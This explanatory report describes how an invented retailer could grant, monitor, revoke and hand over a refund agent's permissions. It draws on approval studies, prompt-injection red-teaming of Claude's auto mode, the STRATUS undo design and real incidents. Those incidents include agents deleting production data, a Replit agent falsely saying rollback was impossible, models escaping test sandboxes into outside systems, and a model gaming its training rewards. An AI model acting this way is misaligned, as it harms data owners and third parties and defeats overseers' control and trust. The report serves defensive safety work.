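In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil propose rating what an agent can do, on a five-level scale from C1 to C5, separately from the autonomy its owner allows, on a five-level scale from A1 to A5. An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy it could have. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lower the level until it is. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, where people do the tasks and call on the agent for help, the team has to redesign the system.

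They describe two deployed systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan a whole repair from a general request (C4), but the company keeps it under supervision (A3) because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but the company allows it only to advise (A2) because nobody can check its answers against an independent record, and a badly sized part is hard to correct once it is down a well.

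With this separation, a good test score doesn't automatically promote the agent. But a single level for the whole agent is too coarse for the retailer, which wants different rules for notes, refunds and closures. Level A3 also includes both actions that a person approves and actions that the agent takes alone because they can be reversed, so the retailer would still have to record the approval rule for each action. The two deployments show how to use the ratings, but they don't establish that the ratings reduce accidents.

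### How well human approval works

Approval is useful only if the person notices bad proposals. The largest body of recent data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks users for approval before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

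A high approval rate is consistent with careful reading. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so adding a person to the automatic check would have made little difference.

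Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product and wants agents to work for longer without interruption. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems and had less to lose than an employee would. Auto mode does worse on less obvious cases. In the earlier post's test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In those misses, it often detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

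Evidence from actual use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

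Users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips these requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy found that users gradually let agents work more independently as they gained experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

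Trust may explain only part of this change. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caution that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have adjusted the product to suit them. Since August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans have started in auto mode, so a similar measurement today would partly reflect the new default.

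Interrupting the agent is a reasonable way to supervise coding, where a programmer can often restore an earlier file. It works badly for refunds, because the payment may go through before a clerk sees it. The retailer therefore has to rely on limits set before the payment and checks made afterwards.

If clerks caught wrong refunds as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop only one or two of every ten wrong refunds and approve the rest. They may do much better, since they know the returns policy, but the retailer should measure how many errors they catch. It can mix in refund proposals that contain deliberate errors, using invented customers and a test payment system so that no money moves. The retailer should tell the clerks that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

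The same problem weakens Microsoft's advice to remove the approval step for triggers that people always approve, because a clerk who approves everything makes every action look ready for promotion. Adjudicators' verdicts should count towards promotion, but a clerk's approvals should count only if that clerk has caught enough of the planted errors.

Users may pay more attention to requests that are fewer and more detailed. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflected taste, but a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a line of code does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each action when the agent's work affects other teams.

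The retailer can divide its attention in the same way. Asking clerks to approve 600 small refunds a week would encourage them to approve without reading. Approval is better suited to account closures, because the agent considers only about 20 a week and an error does more harm. For each one, the clerk should read the customer's history and decide before seeing the agent's proposal. The account closes only if both agree.

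### Restricting the agent or its environment

An organisation can try to control which actions an agent chooses, using instructions, human approval or a second model. It can also restrict the agent's environment, so that the agent has no credentials, network connection or tool for a harmful action. Most organisations do both, but they disagree about which to prioritise when time and money are short.

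Limits in the environment, such as a read-only database role or a $200 daily cap on refunds, apply whatever the agent decides. They also don't depend on the alertness of a clerk, who can approve a bad refund at the end of a long day. However, Anthropic says isolated environments take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. Users may turn isolation off when it gets in the way.

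Environmental limits also can't separate good actions from bad ones of the same kind. The payment company can refuse a $600 refund, but it doesn't know whether a $15 mug arrived broken. The Five Eyes guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access. When an insider asks it to also clean up the firewall logs, it deletes them because its permissions allow it. Narrower access would have protected the logs, but no permission setting could determine which updates were worth installing.

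Anthropic reports three incidents from its own offices that show where each method helps. Auto mode stopped all three. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. A firewall with a short list of permitted sites could also have stopped this. In the second, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Giving Claude credentials that couldn't grant such a role could have prevented this too. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. If its work required permission to stop processes, a simple ban would have been impractical, but a cap on how many it could stop could have limited the damage.

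A good record for an automatic check calls for the same caution as a clean shadow run. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, tried to trick Claude models in auto mode with malicious instructions hidden in what they read. All 720 attempts failed, but these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the repeats added no information, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would support. Even with no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of them.

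Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models were supposed to complete a cyber security benchmark inside a restricted environment. The models found and exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and the task called for hacking, so the conditions were very different from those of an agent handling an ordinary refund request. Still, the test is a good reason not to store the payment key on the agent's machine, even behind a barrier.

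The retailer should restrict the refund agent's environment first because doing so is easy. The agent has four tools, makes all its payments through one company, and doesn't need to browse the web. A programming agent that installs software and contacts many services is harder to confine, so its owner must rely more on checking individual actions. Even at the retailer, the caps only limit how much a wrong decision can cost. The agent could stay within them and still refuse every honest customer whose mug arrived broken.

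## Monitoring the agent after the grant and withdrawing permission

Once the hypothetical retailer's agent can pay refunds, the retailer learns very little from a successful tool call. The payment company confirms that the key, card and amount are valid, but it doesn't check whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

### What to watch

The best measure is the outcome of each decision, such as whether a returned mug was broken on arrival. Because these outcomes can take 60 days to appear, the retailer also needs measures that change sooner.

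One measure to monitor is the reversal rate, the share of the agent's decisions that staff later overturn. This rate is misleading if staff review only the decisions that customers complain about. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses ten customers in a week and wrongly pays ten others $15 each. Three of the refused customers might complain, but none of the customers paid by mistake would. Staff would then overturn three of the 20 wrong decisions and find none of the bad payments. They should therefore check a random sample of the agent's decisions as well.

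Attempts to act outside the agent's permissions do no harm when the payment company or order system refuses them, but they are an early warning. The retailer should count them using those systems' own logs. A refused refund of $21 may only mean that the agent misread a price. An attempt to close an account, which the agent has no permission to do, is more serious.

Drift in the inputs is the quickest sign to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The retailer can compare this week's claim sizes, stated reasons, languages and photo formats with those in the shadow run. In the silent trial of kidney scans, a count of file types could have revealed the change from JPEG to PNG images before any child's outcome was known. Drift shows that the earlier evidence came from different cases, but it doesn't prove that the agent is making mistakes.

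Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful series of actions. Zava's *AI Agent Write Safety* (2026) notes that a stream of valid cancellations can far exceed what any reasonable task requires. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

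When an agent's actions are reviewed matters as much as how many are reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cyber security tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar cites Anthropic's account that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. A refund agent capped at $2,000 a day could pay out about $180,000 in that time.

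### Triggers for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's agent has reached stage 4, where it decides about 540 of the 600 weekly requests for less than $20, and staff decide the other 60 for comparison. The retailer sets its triggers before the stage begins, for the same reason it writes its promotion criteria in advance. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the retailer measures | Trigger | Response |
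|---|---|---|
| Refunds to the wrong person, or payments missing from the agent's log | 1 | Stop |
| Attempts to close an account | 1 | Return to shadow |
| Refused refunds above the $20 limit | 5 in a day | Return to approval |
| Wrong decisions in a weekly random sample of 50 | 4 | Return to approval |
| Wrong decisions in the same sample | 8 | Return to shadow |
| Requests for $18 to $20, usually 30 a week | 50 in a week | Return to approval for those amounts |
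| Share of refunds that prove wrong after 60 days | Twice the staff's share over four weeks | Return to shadow |
| Changes to the model, prompt or tools | Any | Return to shadow |

A stop removes every write permission at once and sends all requests to staff. It suits a fault with an unknown cause, because the next payment could be wrong too. When the agent returns to approval, it keeps its payment permission but waits for a clerk's approval, which helps only if the clerk can recognise the error. A clerk can spot a refund above the limit, but might misread an ambiguous policy the same way the agent did. A return to shadow takes away the payment key, so the retailer can investigate the agent's judgment without risking money.

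A trigger of four errors in the weekly sample of 50 limits false alarms but is slow to detect small increases in the error rate. If the agent's usual error rate is 2%, the sample will contain four or more errors by chance in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 10%, the trigger has a 75% chance of catching the change in the first week and a 94% chance within two. If the rate rises only to 5%, the chance is 24% a week, so detection takes about four weeks on average. Lowering the trigger to three errors would raise that weekly chance to 46% but cause about four false alarms a year.

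Software should apply the responses automatically, including at weekends, but the person who approved the original promotion should have to sign off on any return to a higher stage. Staff must also have time for the extra work. At five minutes each, 540 requests take 45 hours, more than one clerk's working week. If the retailer has no spare clerk, managers will be tempted to switch the agent back on before anyone has found the fault.

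### Cutting off access

Once the retailer revokes the payment permission, the payment company has to refuse the agent's next payment. Removing the tool from the agent's settings may not be enough, because a running session can still hold the old tool and key. The retailer should disable access at the payment company or in the program that issues keys, and then end the running sessions.

Temporary keys can keep working after the retailer withdraws the permission behind them. Suppose the issuing program gave the agent 12 keys in the ten minutes before a stop, each good for one refund of up to $20. Unless the retailer also cancels those keys, the agent could still pay out up to $240. Cached permission checks can cause a similar delay. If the order system caches the agent's permission to add notes for an hour, the agent can keep adding them for up to an hour after the retailer withdraws that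 permission.

Revoking the agent's key may not stop jobs it has already queued, because those jobs may run with other credentials. For example, the agent might place refunds in a queue that another program pays each evening with its own key. The retailer therefore also has to freeze the queue and any scheduled tasks the agent created, and have a person review what is waiting.

The most awkward part of stopping an agent is dealing with half-finished work. Suppose the agent requests a $15 refund, and the stop ends its session before the reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. If a clerk finds no note on the order and pays the claim, the customer could receive $30.

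*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, addresses this by logging each action as incomplete or complete and recording which later steps depend on it. When a step fails, the software can roll back or replan the affected steps without undoing the rest. The retailer could use such a log to list every refund that was incomplete when the agent was stopped. It should then ask the payment company about each one before a clerk or another agent takes over the case, as Zava also advises for writes with an uncertain result. The retailer could also give each claim a unique number that the payment company accepts only once, so that a second payment on the same claim would fail.

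The retailer should use fictitious customers to rehearse stopping the agent, and measure the time from the stop command to the last write that any system accepts. An inactive session may still have a payment queued.

### Undoing what the agent did

Stopping the agent doesn't repair the damage it has already done. The usual remedy for data in the retailer's own systems is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state. Rubrik's rewind tool, for example, takes snapshots of databases, files and settings so that a customer can restore them to their state before an agent's changes.

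Restoring a snapshot can erase valid changes along with the agent's mistakes. If the retailer takes a snapshot at midnight and restores it at noon, it loses every order placed that morning. It also loses the record of the morning's refunds, although the payment company has already sent the money, so the agent or a clerk could pay them again. Before anyone reopens the queue, the retailer has to compare the restored orders with the payment company's records.

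A narrower method reverses only the agent's own changes. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that critical changes should go through an ordinary script, which can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact operation needed to restore it. That operation would delete a note the agent added to an order, or put back an address it changed. If changes depend on one another, the retailer needs to undo them in reverse order. It should also check first whether a clerk has since edited the same field, because the undo would erase the clerk's correction.

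Payments allow only a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. The retailer can ask a customer to return $15 paid by mistake, but the customer may refuse, and the request may annoy someone who did nothing wrong. The retailer can also pay a claim the agent wrongly refused, but by then the customer has had to wait and complain.

The effects of other actions cannot be undone. OpenAI reports that it told its long-running model to post some results only to an internal chat service, but the model also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. Nobody was hurt, but closing the post would have been just as useless if it had contained customers' addresses.

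It is best to catch an irreversible action before it takes effect. A consultant told IT Brew that he had set up a second agent for a cleaning company to hold new job records in a temporary store, so that an employee could catch a duplicate before it overwrote a good record. The retailer could hold small refunds for four hours so that a clerk could cancel them, and suspend accounts for 30 days instead of closing them immediately. Both measures delay the final result, but they give staff time to undo a write that would otherwise be irreversible.

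### STRATUS and the guarantee that repairs make nothing worse

STRATUS, one of the two systems in the survey of operations agents that made changes without approval, builds undo into every repair. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, set out to guarantee that a failed repair leaves a cloud system no worse than before. They measure the severity of a system's state s as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

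Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of machines out of action. The weights w reflect how much each kind of problem matters. Ten alerts, four broken commitments and one failed machine give a severity of 15 if every weight is 1. A complete crash has infinite severity.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs a limited number of commands and measures the severity again. STRATUS keeps the repair if the severity is the same or lower; otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state. In one example, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state, bringing the severity back to 15. In another, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 but then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair.

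The guarantee follows by induction. Let b be the severity when STRATUS first detects the fault. Reading the system changes nothing. A repair that stands can't leave the severity higher than it was before that repair, and undoing a repair returns the severity to its earlier level. However many repairs STRATUS tries, the severity between them therefore never exceeds b. Chen and colleagues state three assumptions:

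1. **A single writer.** Only one agent at a time may change the system. STRATUS enforces this with a lock and restricts its detection and diagnosis agents to reading. The lock governs its own agents, so an engineer who fixed the same component by hand during a repair could lose that fix in the undo.
2. **Faithful undo.** The undo must restore the recorded state exactly. STRATUS rejects any action it can't reverse or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. It keeps the changes in a stack and reverses the latest first.
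3. **Bounded risk.** Each repair may contain at most 20 commands. The proof doesn't need this limit, but without it the system could stay in a worse state for much longer before STRATUS checked the result.

The guarantee applies only between repairs, so real users would have experienced the system at a severity of 30 while the bad image was running. It also covers only what the formula includes. If a repair deleted a customer's record without setting off an alert, the severity might not change, and STRATUS would keep the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undoing a change perfectly remains difficult when it affects an application's own data or an outside service, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

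Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 simulated cloud faults on the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the next best agent. It repaired two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry but not undo its changes. Undo therefore accounted for most of the improvement over a single attempt, probably because each new attempt no longer began with the damage from the last one. The sample is small, and the extra attempts took time. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per fault, compared with 223 for the next best agent.

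On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 faults, while the benchmark's own agent succeeded 9.2% of the time. But in eight ITBench problems, restarting the affected parts removed the fault only because the benchmark didn't reintroduce it. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may fail in practice when the cause is a wrong setting or broken hardware. Both scores measure how often STRATUS repaired a fault, not how often a failed repair left the system worse.

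The retailer could use this design for notes and account suspensions, which its own software can reverse, but not for refunds, which can't be fully reversed and whose results take weeks, not minutes, to appear.

### Three agents that damaged live data

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from a live production database during a code freeze, when Jason Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to write to the database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". The agent had no separate development database, where a mistaken deletion would have destroyed only test data.

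Lemkin recovered the data with the rollback that the agent had told him was impossible, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback systems and developing a planning-only mode. In the post quoted by The Stack, Masad described a one-click restore for a project's entire state. A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that the company had made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering questions about recovery. Separating the databases matters most, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. The agent's false answer about the rollback is a good reason for staff to test the backups themselves rather than ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

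In April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor deleted the live data of the company PocketOS. Zava reports that the agent used an access token created to manage web domains. The token allowed far more than that, and a single call deleted the production storage volume and the backups stored on it. The missing safeguard was a token limited to one kind of operation. Zava doesn't say how much data PocketOS recovered or what the company changed, but recommends keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them and practising a restore.

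The third case harmed someone who had never used the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant had enough access to change the gym's live bookings. It reserved classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't approved that way of getting one, so the missing stage was approval of each change. ASD recommended human approval, particularly when an agent deals with outside services or other users, and advised organisations that build online services to authenticate users properly.

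### How AI companies withdrew and restored access

OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew access from their own models in 2026. OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of the long-running model, and paused it after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't covered. The company then built new tests from those failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added the session monitor. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

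OpenAI published no counts from the replay. It also warns that the model may not repeat the same action each time, so one replay in which nothing goes wrong proves little. One of the misses it rated as low severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The retailer should rate such near misses by what the agent tried to do, as it does in the shadow run.

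Anthropic withdrew training tasks as well as access. In February it discarded three days of a model's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, because the model had begun to game its rewards. Anthropic then resumed training from an earlier saved version. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

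After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. To resume testing, outside testers had to commit to isolating the models, stating what was off limits, and monitoring each run so that it could be stopped. Anthropic's own tests resumed with an automatic check that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better version of the check. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems.

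In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases, including one type in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, and it notified each agency involved. The retailer would likewise need to tell a customer whose account the agent had wrongly changed, because the customer may know of consequences missing from the retailer's records.

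OpenAI withdrew permission in two further cases. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model left its test environment. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the internet blocked during this training until it considers its safeguards adequate. Its own tests had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the models limited internet access.

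OpenAI resumed frontier AI training before outside evaluators had verified its fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they hadn't verified this. Before the retailer restores its agent's payment key, someone outside the team that built the agent should repeat the case that caused the stop and confirm the fix works.

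## Switching to a backup agent built on a different model

The invented retailer still receives refund requests when the company hosting its model has an outage, and when the retailer revokes the agent's payment key because of bad decisions. A backup agent is much better suited to the outage, because whatever caused the main agent's bad decisions, such as a faulty tool or a trick in customers' messages, may mislead the backup too.

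### What triggers a switch

The retailer could handle six kinds of trouble as follows.

| Problem | How the retailer finds out | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Requests time out or return server errors | The backup takes over after several failures in a row |
| Rate limit | The provider returns a "too many requests" error | The harness waits and retries, then switches if the queue keeps growing |
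| Refusal | The provider reports a block, or the model declines in its reply | Staff decide the case |
| Withdrawal of the model | The provider gives notice, or calls to the model start to fail | The backup takes over on a planned date, or at once if there was no notice |
| Worse quality after an update | Scores fall on a fixed set of settled cases, or staff find more errors in their samples | The agent returns to shadow, and the backup takes over if it passes the same checks |
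| Misconduct | The payment company or order system refuses a forbidden action, or a session monitor raises an alarm | Staff take over until someone finds the cause |

One timeout is a poor reason to switch, because the next request may succeed. Engineers commonly use a circuit breaker, a program that counts failures, stops sending requests after a set number and later sends a single trial request to see whether the service has recovered.

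Retrying can make a rate limit worse. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a paper by two engineers at the gateway company Metriqual, describes a test with 100 agents running at once. (A gateway is software that routes requests among model providers.) After a brief server error, all 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval and used up the provider's limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. The usual remedy is to double the wait after each failure and add a random delay so that the agents don't all retry together. Even a retailer with few requests could cause the same problem by sending a day's backlog to the backup all at once.

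Refusals need more care, because a refusal may be correct. If the main agent declines to act on a suspicious message and the harness passes the message to another model, a dishonest customer gets a second chance. Some providers switch models themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that notify the user when a request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked and send the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that its new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. An operator with a clean record for Fable 5 could therefore have some of its work done by a model it has never tested, so the harness should log the switch and withhold write permission from the substitute.

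A provider can also change the model without any block or error. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. The customer's code would keep working, but the answers, speed and cost would change. The retailer can catch this by running perhaps 50 settled refund cases every day.

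The hardest failure to catch is an agent that writes fluently but decides wrongly, because ordinary monitoring measures whether a reply arrived and how long it took. Pandey and Singh give an example in which the model works properly. Two processes read the same conversation history, and each adds a message and saves the result. The later save overwrites the earlier one, so a message disappears, yet the system records every request as successful. If the lost message recorded a $15 refund, the refund agent could write a polite note and pay the customer again.

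Pandey and Singh conclude that the most serious gateway failures are silent ones like this. Their catalogue explains why silent failures last longer than outages, which set off alarms within minutes. It has only five entries, two of them silent, so it can't show how common silent failures are.

A backup in shadow mode can help expose a silent failure. Suppose the two agents normally disagree on 5% of requests, and the figure jumps to 15% the day after an update. One of them has probably changed, and an adjudicator can read the new disagreements to find out which. This check misses any error that both agents make.

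### Cold, warm and hot backups

A **cold** backup exists only as a saved configuration and an account with another provider. It costs almost nothing until the retailer needs it, but nobody knows whether it still works. A **warm** backup receives live requests in shadow mode but has no payment key. The retailer knows how it decides and can activate it within minutes. A **hot** backup already has write permission and can take over within seconds. It may handle a share of the live requests all the time. But with two agents able to pay refunds, both might pay the same one.

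A cold backup can fail because of small differences in what models accept. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists differences between OpenAI's retiring models and their replacements. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning setting that GPT-6.1 Terra does not support. Terra also accepts tool calls through only one of OpenAI's two main interfaces. An agent moved from GPT-5 to Terra without changes could fail on its first request, even though both models come from OpenAI.

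A model on the retailer's own servers would avoid a provider's outages and model retirements, but the retailer would have to keep it running. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source models reported. The main difficulties came from the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment, not from flaws in the models. These reports can't show how often such systems break, but they are a good reason not to assume that a self-hosted backup will start after a year switched off.

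For small refunds, a warm backup is a sensible compromise. If each run costs 10 cents, shadowing all 2,000 weekly requests costs $200 a week, and shadowing a random tenth of them costs $20. Adjudicators cost more, but they have already settled many of the cases for the main agent.

The backup's permissions must depend on its own record, because the main agent's clean record is not reliable evidence of how a different model will behave. Suppose the main agent has reached stage 4, where it pays most refunds under $20 without approval, while the backup has completed only a shadow run. In an outage, the backup should start at stage 2, with a clerk approving each payment. The retailer therefore needs separate accounts for the two agents. If it attached the payment permission to a shared "refund agent" account, the backup would have stage 4 permissions as soon as it logged in.

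Many organisations should fall back to read-only operation or to people instead. In read-only operation, the backup looks up orders and drafts decisions, and staff make the payments. This suits work that can wait. At stage 4, a full day's outage would leave the clerks about 77 small requests, or six and a half hours of extra work, and customers would hardly notice. Keeping a website running is work that can't wait until Monday morning, so the owner of an agent that does it has a stronger reason to pay for a hot backup. Account closures shouldn't fail over at all, because delaying a closure harms no honest customer.

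### Handing over a refund

The order of the steps matters, because for a short time both agents may be working on the same cases.

1. **Revoke the main agent's write permission** and confirm that the payment company refuses its key. The retailer should do this even when the model is down, because the harness may still hold queued payments.
2. **Sort the open cases** into those with a completed payment, those with no payment attempt and those with an uncertain result. The payment company's records decide which is which, since the agent's own log may lack the last reply.
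3. **Settle the uncertain cases** with the payment company, as after any stop, and send those it can't resolve to a clerk.
4. **Transfer the record.** For each case, the backup receives the customer's request, the order as it now stands, the actions already completed and those still pending.
5. **Give the backup its own credentials and the unused part of the daily cap.** If the main agent has paid $1,500 of its $2,000 by noon, the combined limit for the rest of the day is $500. A fresh cap for the backup would let the two agents pay $3,500 in a day.
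6. **Resume with a few cases** and check those decisions before releasing the rest.

Switching back to the main agent takes the same steps in reverse. The retailer should wait until the service has been stable for perhaps an hour. Otherwise, a service that keeps failing and recovering would cause repeated handovers, each of which can leave more payments uncertain.

Suppose a customer is owed $15 for a broken mug. The main agent requests the refund, and the payment company sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness records a timeout and hands the case to the backup. Like the main agent, the backup judges the claim correctly, but it finds no refund on the order and pays again.

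An **idempotency key**, a unique label sent with a payment request, prevents this mistake. If the payment company receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again. The key has to identify the claim, not the attempt or the agent. Ordinary software should create it, for example from the claim number and the item, because two models would probably invent different keys for the same claim. Payment companies may delete old keys after a set period, so the retailer still needs its limit on total refunds for each order.

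The key can't resolve a conflict between two different decisions. Suppose the main agent has decided to pay for the mug but stalls before sending the request. The backup takes over, sees from a new warehouse report that the mug is intact, and declines the claim. Then the main agent's process resumes and sends the $15. The payment company accepts the payment because no earlier one carries that key.

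A **lease** reduces this risk by giving one agent the exclusive right to a case for a limited time, such as five minutes. The agent must renew the lease to keep working, and the backup can take the case only after the lease expires. But a stalled process may resume without checking whether its lease has expired, and it can still send the payment.

A **fencing token** closes the gap. It is a number issued with each lease, always higher than the last. The main agent holds the mug claim with token 7, and the backup later receives token 8. The program that holds the payment key refuses any request with a token older than the newest one for that claim, so the late request with token 7 fails.

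In many descriptions of fencing, the receiving system gets a new token only as part of a write. That wouldn't work here, because the backup declined the claim and never sent a payment. The retailer's lease program therefore has to send token 8 to the payment program as soon as it issues the token. The retailer also needs the idempotency key, because a fencing token can't reverse the $15 payment sent at 10:00.

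### What the backup should read

Models from different companies use different formats for tool calls and instructions, and a prompt tuned to one model may work badly with another. Models also differ in how much text they can process. TecAdmin lists GPT-5's input limit as 272,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and its replacements' total capacity as 1.05 million, so a long coding session on a newer model might not fit into an older backup, though a refund case would fit into either. For the refund agent, the harder choice is whether the backup should read everything the main agent wrote or only the facts of the case.

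A handover can fail if the new model doesn't receive the earlier conversation. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a test program interrupted 750 conversations, passed each to another provider's model, and asked about a fact from earlier in the conversation. The new model's answers showed access to the fact in 99.2% of cases when the model received the full history, but almost never when it received only the customer's latest message.

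The second result follows from the design, because a model can't recall a made-up name that nobody sent it. Pandey and Singh's own description of existing gateways suggests that this stripped-down handover isn't the industry standard, as they claim it is. LiteLLM, for example, forwards the identical request to the next provider, and a request in the usual format already contains the whole conversation. The 99.2% is more useful, though it measures whether the new model could recall a fact, not finish a task.

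Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested how a switch affects the quality of the work. Using nine models from several companies, they had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another finish it. They compared the result with a conversation that the finishing model had written alone. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points in the success rate to a gain of 13. About a quarter of the 72 pairings showed a statistically significant change, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

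The gains came mostly when a stronger model had started the conversation for a weaker one. On questions about a passage of text, some losses arose when the finishing model stuck to its predecessor's earlier answers instead of rereading the passage, which was still available. A backup refund agent might likewise accept the main agent's statement that a parcel arrived late, even though it could check the delivery record with one tool call. The experiments used short text tasks, several of the models are now old, and the switch affected only one turn, so the exact figures won't carry over to refunds.

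*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon Web Services, provides the best recent measurements for agents. It tests switching between a cheaper and a stronger model from the same company partway through coding tasks. The new model always kept the files its predecessor had edited. In some runs it also received the full transcript, and in others it received none. The table shows the share of the quality gap between the two models that each handover retained or recovered, where 0% means no better than the cheaper model alone and 100% means as good as the stronger one.

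| Switch | Files and full transcript | Files only |
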